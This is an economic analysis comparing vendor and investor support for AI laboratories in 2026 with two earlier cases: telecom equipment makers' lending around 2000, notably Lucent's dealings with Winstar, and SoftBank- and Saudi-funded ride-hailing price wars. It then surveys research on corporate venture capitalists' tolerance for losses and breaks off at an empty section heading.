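In the late 1990s, Lucent, Nortel and other telecom equipment makers lent billions of dollars to the carriers that bought from them. The boom ended in 2000 and 2001, and many of the borrowers went bankrupt. No one has yet seen how AI suppliers behave when other investors stop investing, so the telecom bust is the closest evidence on vendor financing in a slump.

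### Why suppliers lent to new carriers

A 1996 US law opened local phone markets to competition, and new carriers began building networks to compete with the old monopolies. They needed switches, cables and radio equipment long before they had enough customers to cover the bill. Suppliers competed for their orders by offering credit. Tech Monitor calls Lucent the most aggressive of these suppliers, which included Nortel and Motorola.

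Lucent had its own reason to look for new customers. AT&T, which had spun it off in 1996, bought about 14% of its output in fiscal 1999 but only 10% a year later, according to *Lucent Technologies Research Report*. Start-up carriers could replace some of those orders if someone financed their equipment. In early 1999 Lucent gave Jato, a Denver internet company, a $50m credit line that paid for almost all of Jato's network equipment. Jato would probably never have got started without Lucent, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* (2001), so Lucent would not otherwise have made most of those sales.

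By September 2000 Lucent had promised customers up to $6.7bn of credit, about 20% of its sales that year. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* put Nortel's promises at $4.1bn at the end of 2000, or about 14% of its sales. Customers had not yet drawn all of this credit.

### How a loan became revenue

Suppose a supplier lends a carrier $100m to buy equipment that cost the supplier $60m to make. The supplier records $100m of sales and $40m of gross profit, although it has spent $60m and received no cash. If the carrier fails two years later, the supplier records the loss then as a bad debt, and the earlier sales stay in its accounts.

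The break-even formula for Nvidia's investments also works for loans. Even if none of the sales would have happened without the financing, a supplier with a 40% gross margin needs to recover 60 cents of each dollar it lends to break even, compared with about 25 cents for Nvidia.

Recoveries on some telecom loans fell far short of either figure. Nortel extended $150m of credit to the carrier NETtel, which went bankrupt in October 2000. eWeek reported that the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4m. If Nortel had lent the full amount and received that entire bid, it would have recovered about 14 cents on the dollar.

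### Winstar, from credit line to bankruptcy

Winstar was a New York phone company that wanted to build a worldwide broadband network. The trustee who liquidated Winstar sued Lucent, and two court rulings in the case describe the companies' dealings in detail.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1998 | Lucent gave Winstar a $2bn credit line and agreed to build its network |
| May 2000 | Winstar repaid about $1.2bn to Lucent and received a second line, with at most $1bn outstanding at any time |
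| December 2000 | Winstar borrowed $200m from Siemens, a competitor of Lucent, and paid $188.2m to Lucent |
| Early 2001 | Lucent refused to pay about $62m for work that Winstar's subsidiary had done on the network |
| April 2001 | Winstar missed about $75m of interest payments and filed for bankruptcy on the 18th |

Under the 1998 agreement, Winstar had to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, according to *Schubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc.* (Sloviter, 2009). Lucent also had to finance products that Winstar bought elsewhere. If Winstar spent 70 cents of each dollar it borrowed from Lucent on Lucent's own products and services, at a 40% gross margin, Lucent earned 28 cents of gross profit and had to recover the other 72 cents from Winstar.

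Winstar had raised almost $1bn from shareholders and $1.6bn from bondholders, and in May 2000 a group of banks lent it another $1.15bn. It used some of this money to repay Lucent's first loan in full. At that stage Lucent's credit was temporary financing until outside money arrived, and other investors had taken over the risk.

Lucent wanted to keep the customer, so it lent again, with weaker security. Once the new loans passed $500m, Lucent could send Winstar a notice to refinance them. The market would have seen such a notice as a sign that Winstar was in serious trouble, and the courts found that Lucent manipulated the notice's timing so that it could make more sales first.

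Rosenthal (2005), in *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc. (In Re Winstar Communications, Inc.)*, heard 39 witnesses over 21 days and concluded that Lucent had "bullied and threatened" its smaller partner, Winstar. Lucent made Winstar buy some equipment early and some that it never needed. Some of this equipment stayed in Lucent's buildings. The contract's penalty for buying too little was at most $3m a year, so Lucent's main leverage over Winstar was its power to stop lending.

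Winstar asked to keep all or half of the money from the Siemens loan, but Lucent threatened to stop lending to Winstar unless it handed over the full amount the contract required.

Lucent's accounts made its business with customers look healthier than it was. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Lucent of a $1.1bn accounting fraud in fiscal 2000. The case included a $125m software sale to Winstar that Lucent improperly recorded at the end of the year. In at least ten transactions, Lucent staff gave customers credits or other incentives to buy without properly disclosing them.

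Winstar owed Lucent about $700m in loans when it filed for bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Winstar Files for Bankruptcy, Blames Lucent* (2001). Winstar sued for $10bn, claiming that Lucent had caused its failure by breaking their agreement. The courts agreed that Lucent should have paid the $62m for Winstar's work. That would have covered most of the missed interest, but Winstar would still have needed someone to pay for the rest of its network.

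The courts also ordered Lucent to return the $188.2m that Winstar had repaid it. A bankruptcy trustee can normally reclaim a payment to a lender only if the borrower made it in the 90 days before filing, but the limit is a year if the lender is an insider. The courts decided that Lucent's control over Winstar made it one. With interest and other costs, Lucent expected a charge of $300m, according to the magazine CFO. The ruling gives today's suppliers a reason to avoid running a struggling customer's business, even if they have invested heavily in it.

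### What the lending cost Lucent

Lucent set aside $2.2bn for bad debts and customer loans in fiscal 2001 and another $1.3bn in 2002, mostly for credit it had promised or lent in earlier years. The $3.5bn total is about half the credit it had promised by September 2000, though Lucent recovered $223m in 2003. The investor Tunguz estimates that suppliers failed to collect between 33% and 80% of their loans, a range too wide to show whether Lucent did better or worse than others.

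Lost sales did more damage. Lucent's revenue in the last quarter of 2000 was $5.84bn, 26% less than a year earlier, and it fell another 28% in the quarter to September 2001, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Business & Finance*. Annual revenue fell from about $34bn in fiscal 2000 to about $12bn in fiscal 2002, partly because Lucent spun off its chip business. Restructuring and asset write-downs cost $12.5bn over 2001 and 2002, more than three times what Lucent set aside for bad debts and loans.

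Some of the lost sales had depended on loans from Lucent. In January 2001 its finance chief, Deborah Hopkins, listed "more selective vendor financing" among the reasons for its poor results, InternetNews reported. Lending less reduced Lucent's exposure to future defaults but immediately lowered its revenue.

### How long the credit outlasted the markets

Vendor credit seems to have kept Winstar building after other funding ended, but only for about four months. Winstar's last large outside loan was the Siemens loan of December 2000. Lucent was still funding Winstar early in 2001, then stopped paying for the work on the network. *Winstar Files for Chapter 11, Sues Lucent*, a news story reposted on an investors' forum, says Lucent also refused Winstar another $90m. A Lucent spokesperson said the company had extended Winstar's payment deadline several times in the previous week and a half.

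Whether suppliers withdrew at the same time as other funders depends on when the markets closed. Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, more than a year before Winstar's bankruptcy, but Winstar raised its largest bank loan after the fall began. Tunguz dates the collapse in funding for new carriers to between January and April 2001. If that is right, suppliers withdrew at almost the same time as everyone else. Nortel cut its promised credit by nearly a third, to $2.8bn, in the first three months of 2001.

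Suppliers' money probably did more to speed up building during the boom. Winstar borrowed about $1.2bn from Lucent before May 2000, when banks and bondholders were also willing to fund it. Tunguz counts 47 new local carriers that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and blames both the loss of funding and $60bn of excess building by companies with the same business plan.

Lucent stopped lending to its customers mainly because it was running short of money itself. In early 2001 it arranged $6.5bn of financing to get through the year, which analysts hoped would keep its debt from being rated junk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. Its lead banks struggled to persuade other lenders to take a share of the main $4.5bn loan, American Banker's *Lucent Debt Syndication a Tough Sell* reported. Knowledge at Wharton noted that Lucent also could not sell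 more shares and had no profits to fund research.

Lucent's loans to customers made this worse. An analyst at the rating agency Moody's told Tech Monitor that vendor financing was one of the key factors the agency was looking at, so every new loan to a weak carrier would have made it harder for Lucent to borrow. A supplier may have most to gain from funding its customers when demand falls, but by then Lucent could no longer afford to.

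### How AI suppliers compare

In a November 2026 speech, Fed governor Barr said that the growth of debt at large AI companies "brings to mind" the telecom cycle, according to Richter. The Fed compared the hyperscalers' capital spending and borrowing since 2020 with those of telecom companies from 1995. The hyperscalers had not yet passed the telecom totals, but Asianet Newsable quotes Barr as saying that "they may do so soon". The Fed compared whole investment booms, and most of the hyperscalers' spending is on their own data centres, so suppliers' support for AI laboratories needs a separate comparison.

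| | Telecom suppliers, 2000 to 2001 | AI suppliers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own finances | Lucent was losing money and struggling to borrow | Nvidia earned $65.3bn in a quarter; Amazon spent $42.4bn more on equipment in a year than its operations generated |
| Customers' income | Winstar could not pay $75m of interest | Anthropic had revenue of $16.3bn in six months; OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in 2026 |
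| Use of capacity | Much of the new fibre lay idle | Computing power is scarce |
| Support against yearly sales | About 20% at Lucent, 14% at Nortel | About 30% for Nvidia's guarantees alone |
| Life of the asset | Decades for fibre, much less for electronics | A few years for chips, decades for buildings and power lines |

Nvidia's guarantees are larger relative to its sales than Lucent's credit was, but much smaller relative to its profits. Lucent reported a profit of $600m from continuing operations in the quarter to September 2000. At that rate it would have needed almost three years to earn the $6.7bn it had promised customers, whereas Nvidia would need less than six months of profit to cover its guarantees. But Lucent made a loss in the next quarter, so profits at the top of a boom are a poor measure of how long a supplier can help its customers.

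The hyperscalers start from a stronger position than Lucent did, but it is weakening. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the Fed found strong cash flow had reduced their need to issue debt, at least until 2026. That year's heavy borrowing makes them more like the telecom companies, though they still have large businesses outside AI.

The most important difference between the failed carriers and the AI laboratories is probably how much they earn from their own customers. Barr said that AI start-ups will eventually have to replace suppliers' money with revenue from paying customers. Winstar failed to do this, while Anthropic already takes in more cash than it spends. OpenAI is between the two, with far more revenue than the failed carriers had but not enough to cover its costs. It also has less debt than Winstar had, and shareholders, unlike lenders, cannot force a company into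 bankruptcy over a missed interest payment. However, the laboratories' commitments to buy computing could put them under similar pressure.

Idle capacity is harder to compare. Tunguz says fibre networks were using less than 0.002% of their available capacity, but that figure seems to include what the same cables could have carried with much better equipment. By contrast, in minutes published in May, advisers to the New York Fed called limited computing capacity a near-term bottleneck (New York Fed, 2026). The shortage is good evidence of demand now but weaker evidence of demand in two years. Telecom parts were also scarce in 2000, but in spring 2001 Cisco wrote off about $2.2bn of inventory it no longer expected to sell.

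Chips also lose value much faster than fibre. Barr warned that newer technology could leave today's chips with little use, whereas the "dark fibre" left over from the 1990s eventually found users, though in some areas this took years. A lender who takes back chips after a default may therefore recover less than one who takes back cables and waits. Laboratories also have to replace their chips every few years to stay competitive. A carrier could run a finished network for a long time without new investors, but a laboratory that lost its funding would soon fall behind.

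### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent in a memo that leaked in late 2025, writing that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue" (Jacobs, *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers*). The technology investor James Anderson, however, told The Guardian that Nvidia's deal with OpenAI had "certain rhymes" with what telecom suppliers did in 1999 and 2000, though it was not quite like it.

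Nvidia's claim was reasonable at the time, because most of its sales went to large companies that could pay with their own money. But after writing the memo, Nvidia guaranteed OpenAI's leases in Ohio. A guarantee resembles Lucent's lending more than a share purchase does, because the supplier loses money if its customer defaults.

Nvidia's guarantees are harder to withdraw than Lucent's credit lines were. Lucent could refuse to lend Winstar more money, though it risked a lawsuit. Once a lease in Ohio begins, Nvidia cannot withdraw its guarantee just because it is short of cash or has lost confidence in OpenAI.

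## Ride-hailing price wars paid for by SoftBank and Saudi Arabia

Between about 2014 and 2019, Uber and its competitors sold many rides for less than they cost to provide, and investors covered the losses. Some of the same investors now fund AI laboratories. SoftBank backed Uber, Didi, Grab and Ola, and Saudi Arabia's PIF bought shares in Uber. PIF also put billions into SoftBank's first Vision Fund, as did Mubadala, which later helped found MGX.

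Unlike Lucent or Nvidia, these investors had no equipment to sell to the companies they funded, so extra sales could not offset losses on the shares.

### Selling rides below cost

A ride-hailing app needs passengers to attract drivers and drivers to attract passengers. Each company therefore discounted fares and paid bonuses to drivers, hoping that the largest network would win. Uber (2019) disclosed in its IPO prospectus that in some places a driver received more for a trip than the passenger paid.

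| Company | Main market | Loss in one year | Large funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Worldwide | $4.0bn (operating loss, 2017) | PIF, SoftBank |
| Didi | China | About $2.2bn (2018) | SoftBank, Tencent, Alibaba, Apple |
| Grab | South-East Asia | About $4.0bn (2019, including food delivery and payments) | SoftBank, Didi |
| Lyft | US | $0.9bn (2018) | General Motors, Alphabet |
| Ola | India | About $0.7bn (year to March 2017) | SoftBank, Tencent |

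Discounts earned Uber little loyalty from riders. In January 2017 hundreds of thousands of people stopped using Uber within days, after critics accused it of trying to profit from a protest. Its competitors then raised more money and cut prices. Uber told investors that in 2018 it had "felt compelled to match or exceed" their discounts. Uber was therefore racing in the same sense as the AI laboratories, because its competitors' spending drove its own.

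Uber's revenue rose 42% to $11.3bn in 2018, but it had lost $10bn since 2016, according to MyJoyOnline's *Uber kicks off bid to become a public company*.

Lyft had no money from SoftBank or a Gulf state fund, but it raised about $5bn before its listing and spent heavily on discounts. Ordinary venture investors and strategic investors were therefore also willing to fund a price war, though on a smaller scale.

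### Saudi money and the first Vision Fund

PIF invested $3.5bn in Uber in June 2016 and received a board seat. Kokalitcheva reported in *Uber Raises $3.5 Billion From Saudi Arabia* (2016) that the deal left Uber's valuation unchanged at $62.5bn, so PIF paid no more than earlier investors in the same round. The investment brought Uber's total balance sheet, including cash and debt, to more than $11bn, according to MEED's *Uber gets $3.5bn cash injection from Saudi fund* (2016).

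In PIF's *Saudi Arabian Public Investment Fund invests $3.5 billion in Uber*, the fund's managing director called the stake strategic and linked it to Vision 2030, the plan to make the Saudi economy less dependent on oil. He also said the fund wanted attractive long-term financial returns. Uber already operated in Riyadh, Jeddah and other Saudi cities, so most of the benefit to local transport would probably have come without the investment.

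SoftBank's first Vision Fund was much larger. PIF promised up to $45bn and Mubadala $15bn, according to Gulf Business' *Saudi/Abu Dhabi-backed SoftBank fund closes with $93bn of capital* (2017). SoftBank itself promised $28bn, including $8.2bn in Arm shares. Apple, Foxconn, Qualcomm and Sharp also invested. SoftBank controlled the fund, which had five years to make investments and would last at least twelve years.

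Mubadala reportedly wanted the fund to own part of Arm (Fortune, 2017). Its motive may have been strategic, because it also owned the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries. But SoftBank said the fund's investors would gain no control over Arm and no special commercial benefit from its business, which would make the stake purely a financial investment for them.

The outside investors put in much of their money as preferred units, which paid a fixed 7% a year. According to press reports, PIF held about $28bn of these units, which would earn it roughly $2bn a year. These payments limited how long the fund could wait for its companies to become profitable.

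### One investor in competing companies

SoftBank invested in Ola and Grab in 2014 and in a Chinese company that became part of Didi in 2015. In 2017 it invested about $5bn more in Didi, and the two agreed to invest up to $2bn in Grab, which was then competing with Uber. SoftBank became a shareholder in Uber in January 2018. By the time Uber listed, the Vision Fund owned 16.3% of it and PIF 5.3%, according to Coinspeaker's *Uber’s IPO Filing Discloses $1.8B Loss, Raising Worries*.

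A simple rule shows what an investor in two competitors should want. Suppose company A spends C on discounts and wins customers worth G, while company B loses customers worth L. An investor that owns a fraction s of each company gains:

s(G − C − L)

If A spends $100m to win customers worth $120m, an investor who owns 15% of A alone gains $3m. An investor who owns 15% of each company loses $15m if all those customers came from B. If only $10m of the $120m came from B and the rest came from people who had never used either app, that second investor gains $1.5m.

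The common owner therefore benefits from discounts only while they bring enough new people into the market. In 2014 ride-hailing was new in most cities, so an investor could reasonably fund several companies at once. As the market filled up, that investor had more reason to want a merger. This is consistent with SoftBank first paying for the price wars and later helping to end them, but what happened in each market is better evidence.

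### How much longer the money kept Uber going

PIF's $3.5bn was enough to cover about ten months of Uber's operating losses at the 2017 rate. The money went to Uber itself, which could spend it directly on discounts.

SoftBank's money did much less for Uber's finances. SoftBank paid about $7.7bn for its stake, but it and its partners bought most of their shares from employees and early investors, including the venture fund Benchmark, at about 30% below the price in Uber's previous funding round. Uber received $1.25bn, enough to cover five months of operating losses at the 2018 rate. SoftBank may have affected the race mainly by letting some return-seeking investors leave without forcing Uber to slow down.

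### Where the price wars ended

| Market | Outcome | What Uber received | SoftBank in both companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Sold to Didi, August 2016 | About 18% of Didi | No, only Didi |
| Russia and nearby countries | Joint venture with Yandex, completed in February 2018 | A minority stake | No, only Uber |
| South-East Asia | Sold to Grab, March 2018 | 27.5% of Grab | Yes |
| India | Uber and Ola still competing in 2019 | – | Yes |
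| Latin America | Didi expanding against Uber in 2018 | – | Yes |

Uber left China two months after the Saudi investment. It had been losing about $1bn a year there, and PIF's money would have let it sustain those losses for longer, but Didi had also just raised $7.3bn. With both companies able to keep spending, neither had much hope of outlasting the other, so the new money may have hastened the deal. It also probably strengthened Uber's position in the negotiations.

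Uber had reportedly lost about $2bn in China, and its stake in Didi was worth about $6bn at Didi's valuation at the time. A company that expects to end a price war by swapping its business for shares in the winner can gain from spending on discounts even if it loses. In the Singapore case, consultants for Uber and Grab argued that Uber's late efforts to improve its business were consistent with leaving the market, because they could raise the business's value to a buyer.

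The strongest evidence that SoftBank ended a price war comes from South-East Asia. In January 2018 Rajeev Misra, who ran the Vision Fund, told the Financial Times that Uber would become profitable sooner if it concentrated on the US, Europe, Latin America and Australia. Uber sold its South-East Asian business to Grab about ten weeks later. Uber gave other reasons for the sale, chiefly its high losses and its plan to list in 2019.

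Uber and Grab told the Singaporean authorities that Uber would have left anyway. They had a legal reason to say this, because a merger does less harm to competition if one of the companies is about to close. Singapore's competition regulator, CCCS, concluded in its *Notice of Infringement Decision* (2018) that Uber would have kept operating until it found another commercial option. Grab's own forecasts had assumed that Uber would compete until at least 2021, nearly three years after the merger ended the contest.

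After the merger ended the price war between Grab and Uber, effective fares rose by 10% to 15%, according to CCCS's *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018), and Grab had around 80% of the market. But Grab kept losing money, partly because it was still competing with the Indonesian company Gojek.

Competition in India and Latin America suggests that a common owner cannot simply call off a race. Uber warned investors that SoftBank's other investments might help competitors to keep cutting prices. When Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi and its South-East Asian business to Grab, it also agreed not to compete with them in China until August 2023 or in South-East Asia until at least March 2023. Didi and Grab remained free to compete with Uber anywhere, and Didi did so in Latin America and Australia.

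On balance, SoftBank and Saudi money made the price wars larger and probably longer until 2017. SoftBank's stakes in both companies may then have helped end one of the wars. The Chinese and Russian deals suggest that heavy losses and an offer of shares could be enough to end a price war without a common owner.

### What became of the investors

Uber listed in May 2019 at $45 a share. At that price PIF's 72.8m shares were worth about $3.3bn, slightly less than it had paid three years earlier. By June 2025 they were worth about $6.8bn, a gain of roughly 7.5% a year since 2016. The main index of American shares rose by more than 12% a year over the same period, excluding dividends.

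SoftBank had paid less, an average of about $34.50 a share. It finished selling in 2022, having received an average of about $41.50.

WeWork did far more damage to the Vision Fund's reputation. SoftBank and the fund had put billions into the office company, which abandoned its planned stock market listing in September 2019. SoftBank then arranged a $9.5bn rescue, although WeWork's value had fallen from $47bn to about $8bn. WeWork went bankrupt in 2023. The rescue is a possible sign of weak accountability for losses, though SoftBank may also have hoped to save part of its original investment.

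The Gulf funds were more cautious. SoftBank announced a second Vision Fund in July 2019 with about $108bn of pledges, including $38bn of its own, according to Arab News' *SoftBank’s second fund launches with pledges of $108bn*. PIF and Mubadala were not among the listed backers. Global Venturing reported that both were considering smaller investments as WeWork's parent company postponed its listing. Almost six months after the announcement, neither had committed any money, according to Fox Business' *Saudis, Abu Dhabi chill to Softbank’s Masayoshi Son and Vision Fund 2*. By February 2020 both had declined to invest, according to Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *SoftBank Vision Fund 2 Fails to Attract Gulf SWF Capital* (2020).

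They made this choice even though the first fund's assets had risen in value by 25% to 30% on paper by the end of February 2019, according to The Economist's *Clouded vision*. PIF kept its Uber shares through years of poor returns but would not give Son another large sum, which looks more like long-term investing than indifference to losses.

The caution was justified. The Vision Fund business lost $23.1bn in a single quarter in the spring of 2022. By then the first fund had sold its stakes in 18 companies, and AGBI's *SoftBank slump not a 'total disaster' for Gulf wealth funds* put the gains from those sales at $8.1bn for PIF and $2.7bn for Mubadala. By the end of 2024 the first fund had made a gross gain of $21.6bn since it began, while the second had lost $22.2bn, according to AGBI's *SoftBank CEO admits failing to deliver returns to PIF* (2025). SoftBank bore most of that loss because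 it had supplied most of the second fund's money.

### How far the comparison with AI laboratories goes

The Gulf funds' refusal in 2020 suggests that sovereign investors can withdraw support after one very public failure. AI laboratories also need far more money than ride-hailing companies did. The $45bn that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 is more than eleven times Uber's operating loss in 2017, and the entire first Vision Fund would have covered little more than two years of cash burn at that rate.

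A merger would be a much harder way to end the race between laboratories. Uber could give up one region at a time and keep the rest, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products around the world. Even if they combined, they would still face Google, Meta and Chinese laboratories. Singapore's regulator could act only after Grab had absorbed Uber's business, when it was "practically impossible" to restore competition. American law would normally require OpenAI and Anthropic to notify the authorities before merging.

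Common owners also have less power over the AI laboratories than SoftBank had over Uber. SoftBank had the right to two seats on Uber's board. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and MGX has no known board seat at any of its three laboratories.

Some of the laboratories' common owners may not want the race to end. In the earlier example, SoftBank would have lost $15m when one company spent $100m taking customers from another. Suppose a chipmaker owns 2% of each of two laboratories, and one spends $100m on its chips to take customers from the other. Its stakes in them lose $2m, but at a 75% margin it earns $75m of gross profit on the chips. Unless it could have sold those chips to someone else, it has good reason to let both laboratories keep spending.

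Slowing down is also more difficult for a laboratory. A ride-hailing company could withdraw a discount within days, but a laboratory's take-or-pay contracts would still bind it even if its owners agreed to end the race. The discounts left ride-hailing companies with nothing lasting because passengers could easily switch apps. People can easily switch chatbots too, but a laboratory keeps the model it has trained and can sell it for a while.

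## Research on corporate and state investors' tolerance for losses

The telecom and ride-hailing booms each depended on a few large backers, so they are weak evidence about investors in general. Economists have studied far more deals, though much smaller ones. Most of this research compares corporate venture capital, the minority investments that established companies make in start-ups, with independent venture funds, which seek only a financial return. Corporate investors seem to wait slightly longer before giving up on a failing start-up, but many stop investing in start-ups altogether within a few years.

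### Why an investor might tolerate failure

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) concluded that the best incentive scheme for getting people to try new ideas tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for long-term success. It also needs job security and prompt feedback on performance.

For example, a team might have two attempts at a problem and a proven method that works half the time. It could instead try a new method, which has an even chance of being useless or of working 80% of the time. If the new method fails on the first attempt, the team goes back to the proven one.

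| Average number of successes | Proven method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pays for both attempts | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Investor stops after one failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The new method is the better choice only if the investor pays for a second attempt after a failure, which the team makes with a different method. Tolerance in this sense means paying for another experiment rather than funding the same one indefinitely.

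Corporate investors have some reasons to be more tolerant of losses than independent funds. Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014), in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, point out that corporate funds are free of the usual ten-year deadline. In a 2000 survey, 68% of corporate funds did not give their managers the share of profits standard in independent funds. Managers on a salary lose less when a start-up fails but also gain less when it succeeds, so this arrangement provides only half of what Manso recommends.

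Tolerance for losses can also do harm. Arping and Falconieri (2009), in *Strategic versus Financial Investors*, argue that strategic aims can weaken an investor's commitment to ending the projects of entrepreneurs who perform badly. A founder who knows that a supplier wants the start-up's orders may expect more money whatever the results, and so have less reason to control costs.

### When a start-up should refuse strategic money

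Hellmann (2002), in *A theory of strategic venture investing*, modelled a start-up's choice between a strategic investor and an independent fund. The answer depends on what the start-up's success would do to the strategic investor's own business:

- If success would help that business, the start-up should take the strategic investor's money.
- If the start-up would compete with it mildly, the founder prefers an independent fund.
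- If the start-up would compete with it strongly, the two kinds of investor should fund it together, with the independent fund in charge and the strategic investor passive.

A contract cannot cover everything an investor might do. *A Theory of Corporate Venture Investing* explains that a corporate investor may give a start-up too little support or use its control selfishly. *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* (2007) notes that this can hurt the start-up's other shareholders as well as its founder.

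Cloud companies fall into more than one of Hellmann's categories because they both supply and compete with the AI laboratories they fund. Google has no voting rights at Anthropic, which resembles the passive role Hellmann recommends for a strong competitor.

The strategic benefit in the investment rule can therefore be negative. Suppose a cloud company requires a 15% return on the hypothetical $10bn stake and expects the laboratory to take $1bn of profit from the cloud company's own models. It would need an expected payoff of about $22.1bn after five years, compared with $20.1bn for a fund with the same required return. The cloud company would stop investing before the fund unless its extra cloud sales made up the difference.

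### Two more months for failing ventures

Because investors' tolerance for failure is hard to observe directly, Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, measured it by how long, on average, venture investors kept funding start-ups that eventually failed. Among companies that later listed on the stock market, those with more tolerant backers were significantly more innovative. Tolerance mattered most for start-ups with a high risk of failure.

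Using the same measure, Chemmanur and colleagues found that corporate investors kept funding failing start-ups for an average of 2.62 years, about two months longer than the 2.46 years for independent funds. The medians differed by only about four weeks. The gap widened to roughly four months when the researchers allowed for each investor's experience, specialisation and reputation.

They also counted patents at 2,129 venture-backed companies that listed between 1980 and 2004, of which 462 had a corporate investor. Those with corporate backing produced 27% more patents in the three years before listing and 45% more in the four years starting with the listing. Other inventors also cited their patents more often. But two years after listing, the companies with corporate backing were losing 38 cents a year for each dollar of assets, while similar companies without it were losing 15 cents.

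Investors' tolerance of failure seems to explain part of the gap in patents between corporate-backed start-ups and those with only independent backers. When Chemmanur and colleagues controlled for it, the gap before listing shrank to about 17%. Corporate investors' knowledge of the industry probably helped too. Start-ups in the same industry as their corporate investor produced 44% more patents before listing than those with only independent backers, whereas other corporate-backed start-ups had no clear advantage at that stage.

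A longer wait may have causes other than patience. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success*, report that corporate managers have often been unwilling to write off failing start-ups because failure would damage their reputations. Managers of independent funds cut their losses sooner because they want to spend their time on the most promising companies. The measure therefore cannot show whether the extra two months reflect a long horizon or weak accountability.

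Evidence from failed start-ups gives some support to the less flattering explanation. Chemmanur and colleagues tracked start-ups' patents for five years after their first venture funding. Corporate backing was associated with a larger rise in patents among start-ups that went public, were bought or were still active, but there was no significant difference among those that investors eventually wrote off. The extra time corporate investors spent on failures therefore did not obviously produce more inventions.

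### Higher prices and lessons from failure

Gompers and Lerner studied 32,364 investments in private companies between 1983 and 1994, about 2,000 of them by corporate investors. By the spring of 1998, 35% of the corporate investments were in companies that had gone public, compared with 31% of those by independent funds. The figure was 39% when the start-up was in one of the corporate investor's own lines of business. After adjusting for the start-ups' age, stage, location and industry, Gompers and Lerner found that only these closely related corporate investments did better than others.

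Corporate investors also paid more, valuing start-ups at an average of $28.5m before investing, compared with $18.1m for independent funds. Part of the gap arose because they bought different kinds of company, but Gompers and Lerner still found a premium of 18% to 30% after adjusting for that.

Investors that accept a lower return or want a strategic benefit would be expected to pay higher prices. If strategic benefits were the main reason, companies should have paid the largest premium in their own industries, where they had most to gain. Gompers and Lerner found no sign of this. They suggest that companies may be willing to pay more in their own field but also know it well enough to avoid bad deals. Inexperience could explain much of the premium they pay in other fields.

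A corporate investor can also learn from a start-up that fails. Zhang (2025), in *From Failure to Innovation*, found that failed start-ups with corporate backing held a higher proportion of patents in fields new to their corporate investors. Those investors were more likely to cite patents containing knowledge they had not explored. Ma had earlier found, in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, that investing in a start-up made a company about 20 percentage points more likely to cite the start-up's patents, and that companies cited patents from both successful and failed start-ups.

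This could make corporate investors more willing to fund risky start-ups, because they still learn something if a start-up fails. It is less clear that this would make them rescue a failing one. If an investor can still use those lessons after the start-up closes, it has less reason to pay for the start-up's survival.

### Programmes that close early

Corporate investors may wait longer than independent ones for a single start-up, but they are much less likely to stay in venture investing. Gompers and Lerner compared 855 corporate and independent investors by the time between each one's first and last investments. They also expressed this time as a share of the period from the investor's first investment to the end of 1994, to avoid counting recent programmes that were still active as short-lived.

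| Average | Corporate investors | Independent funds |
|---|---|---|
| Time funding a start-up that failed | 2.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Number of investments | 4.4 | 43.5 |
| Time from first to last investment | 2.5 years | 7.1 years |
| Share of the available time spent investing | 35% | 72% |

The top row comes from Chemmanur and colleagues and the others from Gompers and Lerner. Corporate programmes that made at least half their investments in their own lines of business lasted longer, investing for 56% of the available time. After Gompers and Lerner adjusted for each programme's start date, these focused programmes lasted almost as long as independent funds.

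Good returns did not always keep a corporate venture programme open. Xerox set up a venture fund in 1988 to build companies from its own research, but closed it before the planned date despite excellent returns. More generally, Gompers and Lerner report that new senior managers often ended programmes they saw as their predecessors' "pet projects", and that companies under financial pressure closed loss-making programmes to improve their reported profits.

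Ma offers a different explanation, based on 381 venture units that American listed companies started between 1980 and 2006. Companies tended to start a unit after their own research had weakened and to close it once that research recovered. A fall of one standard deviation in the number of new patents raised the chance of starting a unit that year by about 26%, and a similar fall in patent quality raised it by 34%. Neither a change of chief executive nor weak shareholder oversight helped predict a closure.

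The median corporate venture unit lasted four years, and 46% invested for three years or less. These short-lived units invested about as successfully as longer-lived ones, so incompetence is unlikely to explain why they stopped. About 27% operated for more than ten years, though some of these stopped investing for long periods in between. Ma may underestimate some lifetimes, because when a company did not announce a closure, he treated the last known investment as the end date. A company can also keep its existing shares after its unit stops buying, but that would matter less to an AI laboratory than to most start-ups, because a laboratory needs new money every year or two.

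Ma's findings suggest that a technology company might lose interest in a laboratory once the company's own models became good enough. But a cloud company might still invest to get the laboratory's computing orders.

Stock market falls have also driven companies out of venture investing. More than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies tried it in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but many withdrew after the market for new listings collapsed in 1973. The typical programme from the late 1960s lasted only four years. Corporate funds recovered to nearly 12% of all American venture capital in 1986, but the crash of 1987 led companies to withdraw again. By 1992 the number of corporate programmes had fallen by a third, and their share of venture capital had dropped to 5%. Independent funds also struggled after both falls, but after 1987 companies cut back more sharply than independent funds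 did.

The third wave came with the dot-com boom. Gompers found that all three waves rose and fell with the wider venture market, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that corporate money steadies start-ups when other investors leave. Corporate investors may have behaved differently after the 2008 financial crisis, as their share of American venture investment had reached 15% by the end of 2011, about twice its long-run average. But their share could also have risen because independent funds cut back more than corporate investors did.

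### State investors and political influence

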